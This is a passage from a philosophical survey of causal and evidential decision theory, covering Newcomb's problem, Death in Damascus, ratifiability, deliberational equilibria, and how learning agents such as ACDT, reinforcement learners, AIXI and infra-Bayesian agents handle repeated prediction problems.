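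Kment finds it unclear why a choice that the past determines isn't a real one, since the past might determine what someone does by determining how they decide. He also offers a counterexample. Suppose you are almost certain that determinism is true and must bet for or against it:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

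Joyce's reasoning implies that you should ignore the first column and bet against determinism to gain a dollar. That seems a very bad bet for someone almost certain of losing $1,000,000.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) answers a related argument by Adam Elga. Elga compared a bet on whether some deterministic laws are true with a version of Newcomb's problem that involves the same laws. Many causal decision theorists want to bet on the laws and also take both boxes. Elga proved, given some assumptions, that no single set of credences leads CDT to recommend both.

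Fusco accepts the proof but denies that the agent must use the same credences in both problems. She treats the laws as a predictor. When the agent learns what the prizes are, it may change its mind about what it is likely to do, and therefore about what the predictor has foreseen.

In one of her examples, a person can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the person would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that they would go. If the person starts out 75% confident that the predictor expected them to stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As they become surer that they will stay, staying looks better still. In a separate problem, another predictor has paid $20 into the person's bank account if she predicted that they would stay, and they can collect $5 by going to Secaucus. Going is better by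 $5 whatever they believe about the prediction. The person can start both problems with the same credences and rationally stay in the first and go in the second, but their credences will differ by the time they choose.

This is a good reply to Elga's proof, but changing the agent's credences doesn't help with the other cases. Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 whatever Suzie's credence in P, and in the guessing game one of the answers is worth at least 1 whatever the player's credence in the guess.

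Kment instead changes CDT. In his view, an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that the facts it can't influence leave that act open. If Suzie assumes that Bet 2 is open to her, determinism implies that P is true, so Bet 2 is worth $1. By the same reasoning, Bet 1 is worth −$1.

Under the resulting theory, an agent should follow EDT if it is certain that facts outside its influence determine its choice, follow CDT if it is certain they don't, and take a weighted average of the two if it is unsure. In the guessing game, a player certain of determinism would leave, while one certain that its choice is undetermined would play.

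This has an odd consequence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent's credence in the million is 0.5:

| What the agent is certain of | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The past makes one act 99.99% likely but doesn't determine it | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The past determines its act | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The beliefs in the two rows seem almost the same, but the values are very different. Kment replies that the difference in belief matters. An agent with the top row's belief thinks that both acts are open, so supposing that one-boxing is open gives it no evidence about the prediction. An agent with the bottom row's belief thinks that only the act it will perform is open, so supposing that one-boxing is open means supposing that it will take one box, which is excellent evidence that the million is there. This explains why the values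 differ so much, but it may not satisfy anyone who thinks that such a small change in belief shouldn't reverse the advice.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson proposed a smaller change, which is that an agent should ignore an outcome of an act if the agent is certain that the outcome would require breaking the laws of nature. Suzie would then ignore the possibility of winning Bet 1 or losing Bet 2, so she would choose Bet 2. Kment objects with a case in which somebody tossed a coin yesterday, and it landed heads with probability 0.4. P is now the proposition that the past and the laws determine that you won't raise your arm. Raising your arm wins $1 if the coin landed heads or if P is true. Keeping it down wins $1 if the coin landed tails and P is true.

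If you are certain of determinism, you know that P is false if you raise your arm and true if you don't. So you have a 0.4 chance of winning if you raise it and a 0.6 chance if you keep it down. But the laws allow you to win or lose with either act, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes neither outcome and, like CDT, recommends raising your arm.

None of these proposals makes a player leave the guessing game if it thinks its choice is undetermined. For offers like the seller's, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest replacing the agent's single set of credences with several and judging each option by the set on which it does worst. Suppose the player's credence that the guess is "zero" ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Each answer is then worth −0.6 at worst, so the player leaves. In Newcomb's problem, an agent following this rule still takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more on every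 set of credences.

They also consider a rule that the agent follow the plan it would have committed to before its first decision. The buyer would then refuse both offers and lose nothing, but if the seller approached him only on Tuesday, he would still buy a box. The rule can also make an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem depend on something trivial. If the agent had decided whether to eat a peppermint before being examined by the predictor, it would take one box, because at that earlier time it would have wanted to commit to one-boxing.

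Some causal decision theorists may prefer to accept the losses. Weatherson argues that defenders of EDT can't treat foreseeable losses as proof of irrationality, because EDT foreseeably does worse than some versions of CDT in other games. This weakens the losses as a reason to prefer EDT, but it doesn't explain why the buyer should pay $1 for a box that he will think is probably empty as soon as he owns it.

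## Can thinking about one's own choice count as learning?

In the guessing game, the player could learn from earlier rounds how good the predictor was. In each round, the answer the player is leaning towards is also evidence, because the predictor has probably foreseen it. Several causal decision theorists think that an agent should use such evidence before acting, and that doing so answers some well-known objections to CDT.

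### Choices that undermine themselves

The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper adapted from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death follows an appointment book that lists the city where the man will be, based on a very reliable prediction made weeks ago. The man dies if and only if he is in the listed city.

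Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the man is 60% confident that the book names Damascus. Fleeing is worth 0.6 and staying 0.4, so under CDT he should flee. But once he decides to flee, he has strong evidence that the book names Aleppo. If his credence in Aleppo rises to 0.9, staying is worth 0.9 and fleeing only 0.1, so he should stay. If he then decides to stay, the same reasoning implies that he should flee.

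The man has no safe option, but Egan's psychopath button offers one. Paul can push a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather not die himself, and he thinks that only a psychopath would push the button. Pushing it would not make him a psychopath. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, gives the case these utilities:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
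|---|---|---|
| Push | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Paul is certain that psychopaths would push and nobody else would, and starts out 99% confident that he isn't a psychopath. CDT then values pushing at 0.01 × (−90) + 0.99 × 10 = 9. Egan concluded that CDT recommends pushing, although he and the people he consulted found pushing clearly irrational.

If Paul decides to push, however, he should become certain that he is a psychopath. Pushing is then worth −90, which gives him a reason to refrain. If he decides to refrain, he should become certain that he isn't one. Pushing is then worth 10, which gives him a reason to push.

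Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that such examples add nothing to the case against CDT beyond what Newcomb's problem already provided. But in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the agent believes about the prediction. Paul has no option that is better whatever he believes, so his beliefs about what he will do matter.

### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in an attempt to make EDT recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes. Weirich and William Harper adapted it to CDT in the 1980s. Let δA be the decision to do A. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, counts A as ratifiable when, for every alternative B,

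U(A | δA) ≥ U(B | δA)

where

U(B | δA) = Σ P(K | δA) × V(B & K)

Both sides of the inequality use the agent's credences on the supposition that it has decided on A. EDT instead evaluates each option on the supposition that the agent takes that option. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who supposes that it will take one box is 95% confident of the million, but would still get $1,000 more by taking both. Only two-boxing is therefore ratifiable.

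Neither of Paul's options passes the test:

| What Paul supposes he has decided | Value of pushing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| To push | −90 | 0 |
| To refrain | 10 | 0 |

The man in Damascus is in the same position unless he can let a coin choose his city. If Death can't foresee the toss, deciding to toss leaves the man with a credence of 0.5 in each city. Staying, fleeing and tossing are then all worth 0.5, so tossing is ratifiable. Weirich ruled this out by imagining a Death who finds out about any toss and looks for the man wherever he is.

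Harper, Weirich and Sobel held that a rational agent may choose only ratifiable acts. This rule would forbid both of Paul's options, and in other cases it would require a bad option. Joyce discusses an example by Anil Gupta, in which someone can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or abstain. People inclined towards cigars would do slightly better with cigarettes, and those inclined towards cigarettes would do slightly better with cigars. Both groups would do much worse by abstaining, which is best only for people inclined to abstain. Abstaining is therefore the only ratifiable option. But Joyce thinks it would be crazy for someone who is almost sure they will smoke to abstain just because the other options aren't ratifiable.

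### Deliberation as a series of updates

Skyrms proposed a model in which an agent gradually changes its credences about its own acts. The agent repeats two steps:

1. Work out the causal expected utility of each act, using its present credences about the states.
2. Become more confident that it will perform acts that look better than the status quo, become less confident about acts that look worse, and adjust its credences about the states to match.

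The *status quo* is the average value of the acts, weighted by the agent's credences that it will perform them. Joyce explains that finding that an act looks best should make an agent more confident of performing it, because an agent that considers itself free expects to do what it thinks best.

The process stops at an *equilibrium*, where the agent's calculations give it no reason to change its credences. Suppose that Paul's credence that he will push rises by 0.015 for every unit by which pushing looks better than refraining, and falls by the same amount for every unit by which it looks worse. His credence that he is a psychopath always equals his credence that he will push, so if both are *x*, pushing is worth 10 − 100*x*.

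| Round | Credence that he will push | Value of pushing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 9 | Push |
| 2 | 0.145 | −4.5 | Refrain |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.25 | Push |
| 4 | 0.111 | −1.13 | Refrain |
| Equilibrium | 0.1 | 0 | Tie |

The swings halve each time, and Paul ends up 10% confident that he will push. If he moved by 0.02 per unit instead, his credence would swing between 0.01 and 0.19 forever. Joyce illustrates the model with a more gradual rule, which multiplies the credence in each act by the act's value divided by the value of the status quo, on a scale where the worst outcome is worth zero. Under that rule, Paul's credence would rise from 0.01 to 0.011 in the first round and approach 0.1 without overshooting.

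Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, shows that there is always at least one equilibrium if the numbers of acts and states are finite and small changes in the credences never make the updating rule jump. There may be several. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take a red, a green or a transparent box. The transparent box always contains £100, and a predictor has filled the others:

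| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the predictor is perfect, an agent who is certain of taking the transparent box is at an equilibrium, because every box then looks worth £100. An agent with a credence of 2/3 in taking red and 1/3 in taking green is also at an equilibrium, where both of those boxes look worth £110. Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational agent would be at an equilibrium with the highest value, here the one at £110.

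### What does the agent learn?

As Paul deliberates, he updates on a fact about himself, which is whether pushing currently looks better or worse to him. This fact is new to him only because he hadn't yet done the calculation. Joyce grants that a perfectly rational agent would already know the values of its acts, and so would never have Paul's starting credences. Arntzenius also treats step-by-step deliberation as a way to find the equilibrium that an ideally rational agent would be in from the start. An agent who is less than ideal learns by deliberating in the same way that someone learns by working through a proof.

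What Paul learns by deliberating also depends on his decision rule, unlike what he would learn from a clinical trial. This is awkward for the separation thesis, since some defenders of CDT count reflection on one's own choice as part of building a world model, before the decision rule is applied. An agent who follows EDT values pushing at −90 from the start, so it expects to refrain and becomes certain that it isn't a psychopath. An agent who follows CDT and has the same starting credences ends up 10% confident that it is one.

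Ellery Eells applied EDT's defence in the smoking case to Newcomb's problem, and later based a version of that defence on deliberation. In that version, if an agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. Simon Huttegger developed this idea in 2023 using Skyrms's model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

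### Does CDT require deliberation?

Joyce thinks Egan misapplied CDT by having agents act on their starting credences. In his view, an agent should always evaluate its acts by its current credences, but should act on those evaluations only if its credences reflect all the freely available evidence about what its acts would cause. He calls this requirement *Full Information*.

He compares Egan's agents to a blackjack player who has seen only one of her two cards. She calculates that she has a 0.4 chance of holding at least 17, which makes asking for another card look better than standing. The calculation may be correct, but it would be silly to act on it when she could look at her other card for free.

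Joyce applies the requirement to another of Egan's cases, in which you must decide whether to shoot a despot. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and makes them miss. Shooting is worth 10 if you lack the lesion and −30 if you have it, and refraining is worth 0. If you start with a credence of 0.2 that you have the lesion, shooting is worth 2. But finding that you favour shooting is evidence that you have the lesion. You stop getting such evidence only when your credence in the lesion reaches 0.25. Shooting is then worth 0, so CDT permits either act.

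This argument works only if the agent's inclination is evidence about the state. Joyce imagines a device in your brain that has a 0.2 chance of producing the lesion at the moment of choice, whatever you were inclined to do. CDT then recommends shooting, and Joyce thinks this is right because you would be accepting a good bet.

Joyce says that this kind of deliberation is already part of CDT, but Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, regards Full Information as an addition. He thinks CDT ranks the options at every moment by the agent's credences at that moment, whether or not those credences have settled. On his view, Egan's mistake was to apply advice based on the agent's initial beliefs after those beliefs had changed. Thinking takes time, and an agent who has to act before reaching an equilibrium can rationally do what looks best at that moment.

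Paul's case supports Armendt on this point. Suppose Paul uses CDT to decide whether to keep deliberating. By his starting credences, pushing now is worth 9, while continuing is worth only 0.9 if he expects further thought to leave him with a one-in-ten chance of pushing. CDT therefore recommends pushing now, much as it recommended that Professor Finkelstein's volunteer not look in the white box. Joyce can reply that Paul isn't yet entitled to act on these values, but that reply relies on Full Information, so it can't be used to derive Full Information from CDT.

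### Should deliberation end in an act?

Once Paul reaches the equilibrium, Joyce thinks he may push, refrain or let a coin decide. Paul knows that he will regret whichever of the two acts he decides on, but Joyce doesn't think this rules out either one. At the equilibrium, there is a 0.1 chance that pushing would be a mistake with a loss of 90, and a 0.9 chance that refraining would be a mistake with a loss of 10, so the expected loss from either act is 9.

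Arntzenius takes foreseeable regret more seriously and holds that a rational person should never expect to regret a decision. He therefore counts Paul's final state of mind, in which Paul is 10% confident that he will push and 90% confident that he will refrain, as a *mixed decision*. His theory gives a standard for whether Paul's credences about his acts are rational but not for which act is rational, which he admits is "odd, to say the least". In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that Arntzenius's proposal relies on a miscalculation of expected utility in many such cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

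Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both approaches because they think deliberation should settle on an option. Ahmed asks how Paul could be 90% confident that he will refrain while being indifferent between refraining and pushing. He suspects that such a person has given up his agency. Schwarz replies that someone facing two equally good haystacks can resolve to take one and then be confident of taking it while remaining indifferent.

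This comparison helps less than it seems to, because resolving to take one haystack doesn't make the other look better, whereas if Paul resolved to refrain, pushing would look better again. He has to remain exactly 90% confident. Schwarz also suggests that in such cases a process below the level of conscious reasoning selects the act. Paul would then control how inclined he is towards each act but have only probabilistic control over what he does. That makes the position coherent but concedes much of what Ahmed says about agency.

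Ahmed also tries to show that CDT implies that one should push the original button, A. He imagines a second button, B, which also kills all psychopaths but costs a small fee. People push B whether or not they are psychopaths, so someone confident of not being a psychopath should prefer pushing B to doing nothing. Under CDT, anyone who has to choose between A and B should push A, because it saves the fee whether or not they are a psychopath. Ahmed infers that pushing A must be better than doing nothing.

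Schwarz answers that the value of pushing A depends on the agent's other options. If the only options are A and B, a follower of CDT expects to push A, concludes that they are a psychopath, and values A at −90. If the options are A and doing nothing, A is worth 0 at the equilibrium. Ahmed's inference would work only if the agent's beliefs stayed the same when the options changed. Schwarz's reply is convincing, because an agent's expectations about its own choice should depend on its options.

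A more serious difficulty is that people who deliberate as Joyce recommends could do worse on average than if they all refrained. If everyone in Paul's position refrained, each would get 0. Suppose instead that one in ten pushed, in line with the equilibrium credences, and that only psychopaths pushed. Each person who pushed would get −90, and the average across the whole group would be −9, even though CDT values pushing at 0 at the equilibrium.

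### Theories that pick an option

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood proposes a theory that stays close to CDT but gives the answers Egan wanted. As *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* explains, the theory compares an act's utility in each state with the average utility of the available acts in that state. It then weights these differences by the agent's credences in the states given the act.

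If Paul is a psychopath, pushing is worth −90 and refraining is worth 0. The average is −45, so pushing scores −45 relative to it. If he isn't a psychopath, pushing is worth 10 and refraining is worth 0. The average is 5, so refraining scores −5. Paul is certain that he is a psychopath given that he pushes, and certain that he isn't given that he refrains, so these are the final scores and he should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $500 above the average in each state, so the theory still recommends it.

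Gallow and David Barnett instead proposed that ratifiability comes in degrees. With two options, A and B, the degree to which A is ratifiable is

U(A | A) − U(B | A)

and the agent should prefer the option with the higher degree. For Paul, pushing has a degree of −90 − 0 = −90, and refraining has a degree of 0 − 10 = −10. Neither is ratifiable, but refraining comes much closer.

Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that this rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will choose and that looks better than every alternative given what choosing it reveals. For example, suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 9 if the agent chooses A, but A is worth 0 and B is worth 5 if the agent chooses B. The degree is 1 for A and 5 for B, so the rule favours B, even though an agent who is going to choose A can see that A is better.

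### Back to the guessing game

The player in the guessing game gains 3 if the predictor guesses wrong, loses 1 if the predictor guesses right, and gets 0 by leaving. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, none of these options is ratifiable:

| What the player supposes it has decided | Value of "zero" | Value of "one" | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| To say "zero" | −0.96 | 2.96 | 0 |
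| To say "one" | 2.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| To leave | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row assumes that a player who leaves would find the two guesses equally likely. With any other credences, one of the answers would be worth more than 1, and leaving would look even worse by comparison.

Deliberation doesn't help the player leave. The only equilibrium is the even split described earlier, with a credence of 1/2 in each answer and none in leaving. Each answer is then worth 1, so the player still plays.

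Joyce's reply to Egan therefore doesn't carry over to this game. Paul's deliberation lowers the value of pushing until refraining is just as good, so CDT at least permits him to refrain. The player's deliberation never lowers the values of both answers to that of leaving, because the two answers' values always add up to 2. CDT would still require a player who met Joyce's Full Information requirement in every round to play.

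The player also can't have learned everything relevant about itself. At the equilibrium, it considers the two guesses equally likely, but the predictor is almost sure what the player will say. If the player knew as much about its own decision-making as the predictor does, it could work out the guess and say the other number. Introspection gives the player some evidence about its choice, but weaker evidence than the predictor has.

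The theories designed for Egan's cases do better here. The average utility of the three options is 2/3 whichever number the predictor guessed, so on Wedgwood's theory leaving scores −0.67 and each answer scores −1.63. Graded ratifiability has to be extended to handle three options. If the player compares each option with its best rival, the degree of ratifiability is −1 for leaving and −3.92 for either answer, so the player should leave. But if the player compared only leaving and "zero", the degrees would be −1 and −0.96, which slightly favours playing.

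Like the buyer of boxes, a player can profit by tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. The average profit here is 1, so the player has no need to leave. Tossing is also ratifiable, because no option looks better if the player supposes it has decided to toss. Under a rule like Harper's, which permits only ratifiable acts, the player would therefore have to use the coin. Without such a coin, the rule would forbid every option, including leaving.

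Joyce rejects that rule and doesn't count ratifiability as a reason to break a tie. He would therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and saying "zero", although the coin would improve the player's average result by 1.96.

As a shortcut for unstable problems, Armendt recommends that an agent who can see that deliberation will end in a tie just pick one of the tied options. This is reasonable for the man in Damascus, who can only choose between two equally dangerous cities. In the guessing game, the tie is between the two answers, and a player who just picks one will lose 0.96 on average if the predictor can foresee how it picks.

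Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, discuss another counterexample by Ahmed, aimed at Joyce's treatment of unstable cases. They conclude that CDT's dependency hypotheses leave out something an agent should consider, and propose replacing CDT with functional decision theory. This theory can recommend an act that is worse than another in every state CDT considers.

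## What does an agent learn from facing the same predictor many times?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows from the start how the predictor works. An agent that doesn't know this would have to rely on experience. Suppose it faces the same predictor every day, chooses the opaque box or both boxes, and then sees what was in the opaque box. In 95% of rounds the contents match its choice, meaning that the million is there if it took only the opaque box and missing if it took both.

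Repeated play can change what CDT recommends even if the agent learns nothing about causes. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking one box today costs $1,000 and puts $1,000,000 in tomorrow's box. CDT then recommends taking one box on every day but the last. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) rules this out by requiring that participants care only about the money from a single round, which probably means that nobody may play twice. We can also rule it out by supposing that the predictor examines the agent afresh every morning and ignores its earlier choices.

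### Two explanations of the same record

Under the *influence hypothesis*, the agent's choice affects the box and makes its contents match the choice 95% of the time. Under the *foresight hypothesis*, the predictor detects a disposition that also causes the agent's choice, and the choice has no effect on the box. Both hypotheses give a match a probability of 0.95, so each round multiplies the odds between them by 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1. Like the smoker who read only surveys, the agent can't learn from these rounds which hypothesis is true.

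CDT's advice therefore depends on the agent's prior. CDT recommends taking one box when *r*, the agent's credence in influence, is above 1/900, or about 0.0011. The threshold is low because taking one box is better by $899,000 if there is influence, while taking both is better by only $1,000 if there isn't.

The record can push *r* past this point by ruling out other explanations. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.001 in influence, 0.009 in foresight and 0.99 in chance, the hypothesis that somebody fills the box by tossing a coin. At first it takes both boxes, except for a few trials of taking one. After 20 rounds with 19 matches, the odds of influence against chance and of foresight against chance have each grown by a factor of 1.9¹⁹ × 0.1, or about 20,000. The agent's credence in influence is now about 0.1, so it should take one box.

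Foresight is still nine times as likely as influence, as it was at the start. If the agent had started with a credence of one in a million in influence and 0.01 in foresight, *r* would have levelled off at about one in 10,000, and the agent would have kept taking both boxes. In the long run, an agent that follows CDT takes one box only if its initial credence in foresight was less than 899 times its initial credence in influence.

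### Choosing by a coin

The agent could test the two hypotheses by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee, and taking one box on heads and both on tails. If its choice influences the box, the contents will still match the choice 95% of the time. If the predictor only foresees its disposition, they will match half the time. Each match multiplies the odds of influence by 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. Ten tosses with five matches would divide the odds by about 4,000.

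Whether CDT recommends this experiment depends on *r*. At *r* = 0.001, taking both boxes is better by $100, so letting the coin decide costs $50 on average. A match would raise *r* to 0.0019 and make taking one box better by about $709. One toss adds about $355 to the expected value of the next round, which is more than the $50 it costs, so it is worth making if there is a next round.

At *r* = 0.1, by contrast, taking one box is better by $89,000, so a toss costs $44,500. Even a toss that settled whether the agent's choice makes a difference would add only $900 to the expected value of each later round, since the agent has a 0.9 chance of learning that it can safely take the extra $1,000. With fewer than 50 rounds to come, the agent should keep taking one box, which means it never learns the answer.

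The agent also needs to be right that the predictor can't predict its coin toss. Neal points out that a predictor who simulates people's thoughts in detail might have to simulate their surroundings too, perhaps including coin tosses. A mental substitute, such as taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number, might be just as predictable. If the agent wrongly believed its coin was unpredictable, ten matches in a row would raise its *r* from 0.001 to 0.38.

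The agent might also think that its deliberate choices influence the box but that choices it leaves to a coin do not. Even a perfect coin couldn't rule this out, because the tosses would give the same results as if the predictor merely foresaw the agent's choices. In a clinical trial, researchers assume that a pill works the same way whether the patient or a coin chose it. An agent that doubts the corresponding assumption about its own choices can't remove the doubt by tossing coins.

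### Learning by trial and error

Some learning agents have no causal hypotheses. They keep a running estimate of the reward from each act, usually take the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that any such *reinforcement learning* algorithm would learn to take one box in the repeated problem, because that gets it the money.

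If the predictor foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, the agent's averages will approach $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for both. But Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a predictor that foresees only the probabilities with which the agent chooses. Taking one box pays 10 if the predictor expected one-boxing and 0 otherwise, while taking both pays 15 or 5 in the same two cases. The predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability that the agent takes one box.

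Suppose the agent takes one box 90% of the time. It averages 9 when it takes one box and 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14 when it takes both. It therefore moves towards taking both boxes, and its average falls towards 5, although always taking one would have earned it 10. Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent keeps exploring, ends up with accurate estimates and increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which in this problem means always taking both boxes. Like the unforeseeable coin, the agent's random trials let it compare both acts under the same forecast.

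An agent that stops exploring early may settle on taking one box, because it no longer sees what taking both would get it. In some problems, an exploring agent can't settle. In a repeated Death in Damascus, for example, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and an agent that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimate never follows that policy. Kosoy acknowledged in the same discussion that a predictor of probabilities is harder to learn about.

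### CDT with extra arrows

Stuart Armstrong proposed a version of CDT that can learn to take one box. He called it ACDT, for "(a)causal decision theory". An agent that follows it does the following:

1. Cut every arrow into its decision on the causal graph, as the do-operator does.
2. Consider graphs with new arrows from the decision to any other variable, including earlier events.
3. Use experience to find out which graph predicts best.
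4. Choose the act with the highest expected utility on that graph, as CDT does.

ACDT does not specify what the new arrows represent. They could represent influence on the past, or something more complicated that involves a predictor.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent compares two causal graphs, one with an arrow from its choice to the forecast and one without. Once the agent cuts the arrows into its choice, the forecast is unrelated to the choice in the second graph, so each match between them has a probability of 0.5. If the forecast matched the choice in 19 of 20 rounds, the agent's credence in the arrow from choice to forecast would rise from 0.001 to 0.95, and the agent would take one box.

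This may not be a discovery, because the comparison leaves out the foresight hypothesis, on which a disposition causes both the choice and the forecast. That hypothesis would have predicted the record equally well, but ACDT excludes it by cutting the arrow from the disposition to the choice. The record therefore favors the extra arrow only over the hypothesis of chance.

If the predictor in the guessing game were right every time, an agent that starts with a credence of 0.01 in the arrow would leave after seven losses. Its credence would then be about 0.55, above the 0.51 at which leaving looks best. Armstrong also applies ACDT to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent playing against an identical copy of itself learns that the two always act alike, so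 it cooperates.

### When a correlation should not count

If ACDT counted every correlation as influence, it would give the same advice as EDT. Many people think EDT gives bad advice in a case called *XOR blackmail*. A house has a 1% chance each year of a termite infestation that costs $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both.

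Once the letter arrives, paying is excellent news, because it means that there are no termites. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, since the money can't affect the termites. Over 1,000 years, the two policies would have these results on average:

| Policy | Letters | Infestations | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 990 | 10 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 10 | 10 | $10,000 |

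With enough experience, an ACDT agent can learn that an arrow from its decision to the letter improves its predictions and that an arrow to the termites doesn't. It will then refuse to pay, though it may need more evidence than a CDT agent before it does. It must also take into account the years without a letter. In years with a letter, every payment coincides with a house free of termites and every refusal with an infestation, so an agent that looked only at those years would conclude that paying keeps termites away.

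ACDT can also recover when a hidden cause misleads it. The smoker's headaches, for example, come from stress, and he smokes mostly on stressful days. An arrow from smoking to headaches fits his diary, so he might quit, hoping to have headaches on only 20% of days. He would instead have them on 50% of days and could then drop the arrow. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an agent that switches to one box because of its new arrow keeps finding the million, since the predictor foresees the switch too. An ACDT agent can therefore distinguish these cases by acting on a correlation and seeing whether it lasts.

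### Where experience doesn't help

In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains $4,950 per round on average, while one that would refuse gains nothing. But after heads, paying only loses the agent $100, so both CDT and EDT recommend refusing.

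ACDT also refuses to pay. The agent decides only after heads, so a causal arrow from that decision can't lead to a payment that happens only after tails. If the game came up often, the agent might notice that those who pay after heads get rewarded in other rounds. But Armstrong thought it more natural to change the theory so that the arrows start from the agent's whole policy instead of a single decision.

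Other arrows are untestable because the agent never sees the result. Some philosophers and AI researchers have suggested that agents who can never meet or communicate might still trade, each doing something the others value because it expects similar agents to do the same. An agent that tried this would never see whether they did. Armstrong compares this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the money goes to a charity that may not exist. Every observation is equally likely with or without the arrow, so the agent's credence in the arrow doesn't change unless the agent generalises from predictors it has met.

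### What would an ideal learner do?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no computer could run exactly. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI gives some credence to every environment that a computer could simulate, updates these credences on what it observes, and plans using the resulting mixture. Its hypotheses are programs that take its acts as inputs and output its observations.

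Kosoy remarked that AIXI would learn to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, because it would predict that taking one box makes the money appear. On this view, we could regard AIXI as following CDT, but the "causal" relations it learns are not physical ones. A program can connect the act to the reward without describing a predictor, a sealed box or any earlier event.

Critics reply that an experienced AIXI would know that sealed boxes don't change their contents, so it would favour programs in which the contents are already fixed, and take both boxes. But those programs also have to account for the match between the contents and AIXI's choices. Suppose the predictor has been right 100 times in a row and AIXI's choices followed no simple pattern. A program that reads each choice can predict the contents with one short rule, while a program that ignores the choices needs about 100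 extra bits to list them. AIXI's prior halves with each extra bit, so the program that ignores the choices starts with a much lower prior.

A program could avoid the penalty by working out what AIXI will choose. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's hypotheses don't include environments that contain AIXI itself, and that the proofs of its good performance don't apply in those environments. A predictor that ran AIXI exactly would create such an environment, though one that used a shortcut might not. Kosoy's prediction is therefore plausible for many predictors, but it doesn't follow from the theorems about AIXI.

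This also depends on AIXI trying both acts. If AIXI had always taken both boxes and found the opaque one empty, the hypothesis that the box is always empty would fit its record just as well as the hypothesis that the contents follow the choice.

Kosoy drew a broader conclusion that conflicts with the separation thesis. In her view, a world model has meaning only together with a method for learning models of that kind, so a decision theory can't take the model as given. AIXI supports part of this argument. Its hypotheses treat its acts as inputs, so they can't include a cause of those acts, and AIXI can't represent the foresight hypothesis as a causal graph would. AIXI chooses one box partly because of the form of its world model.

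### Infra-Bayesian agents

Kosoy has helped develop *infra-Bayesianism*, an approach for agents whose hypotheses don't include a full description of the world. Such an agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has a basis for them. Otherwise, it considers a set of possibilities and judges each policy by how well it does in the worst one.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version and tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $10 in place of the million and $1 in the transparent box. The agent chose a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy *a* read this policy and forecast one-boxing with probability *p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*). The agent's average reward was therefore

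10 × [*p*(2*a* − 1) + 1 − *a*] + (1 − *p*)

This increases with *p* when *a* is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent always took one box above that accuracy and always took both below it, which is the best policy in each case. At an accuracy of 95%, it could expect $9.50 from one box and $1.50 from both.

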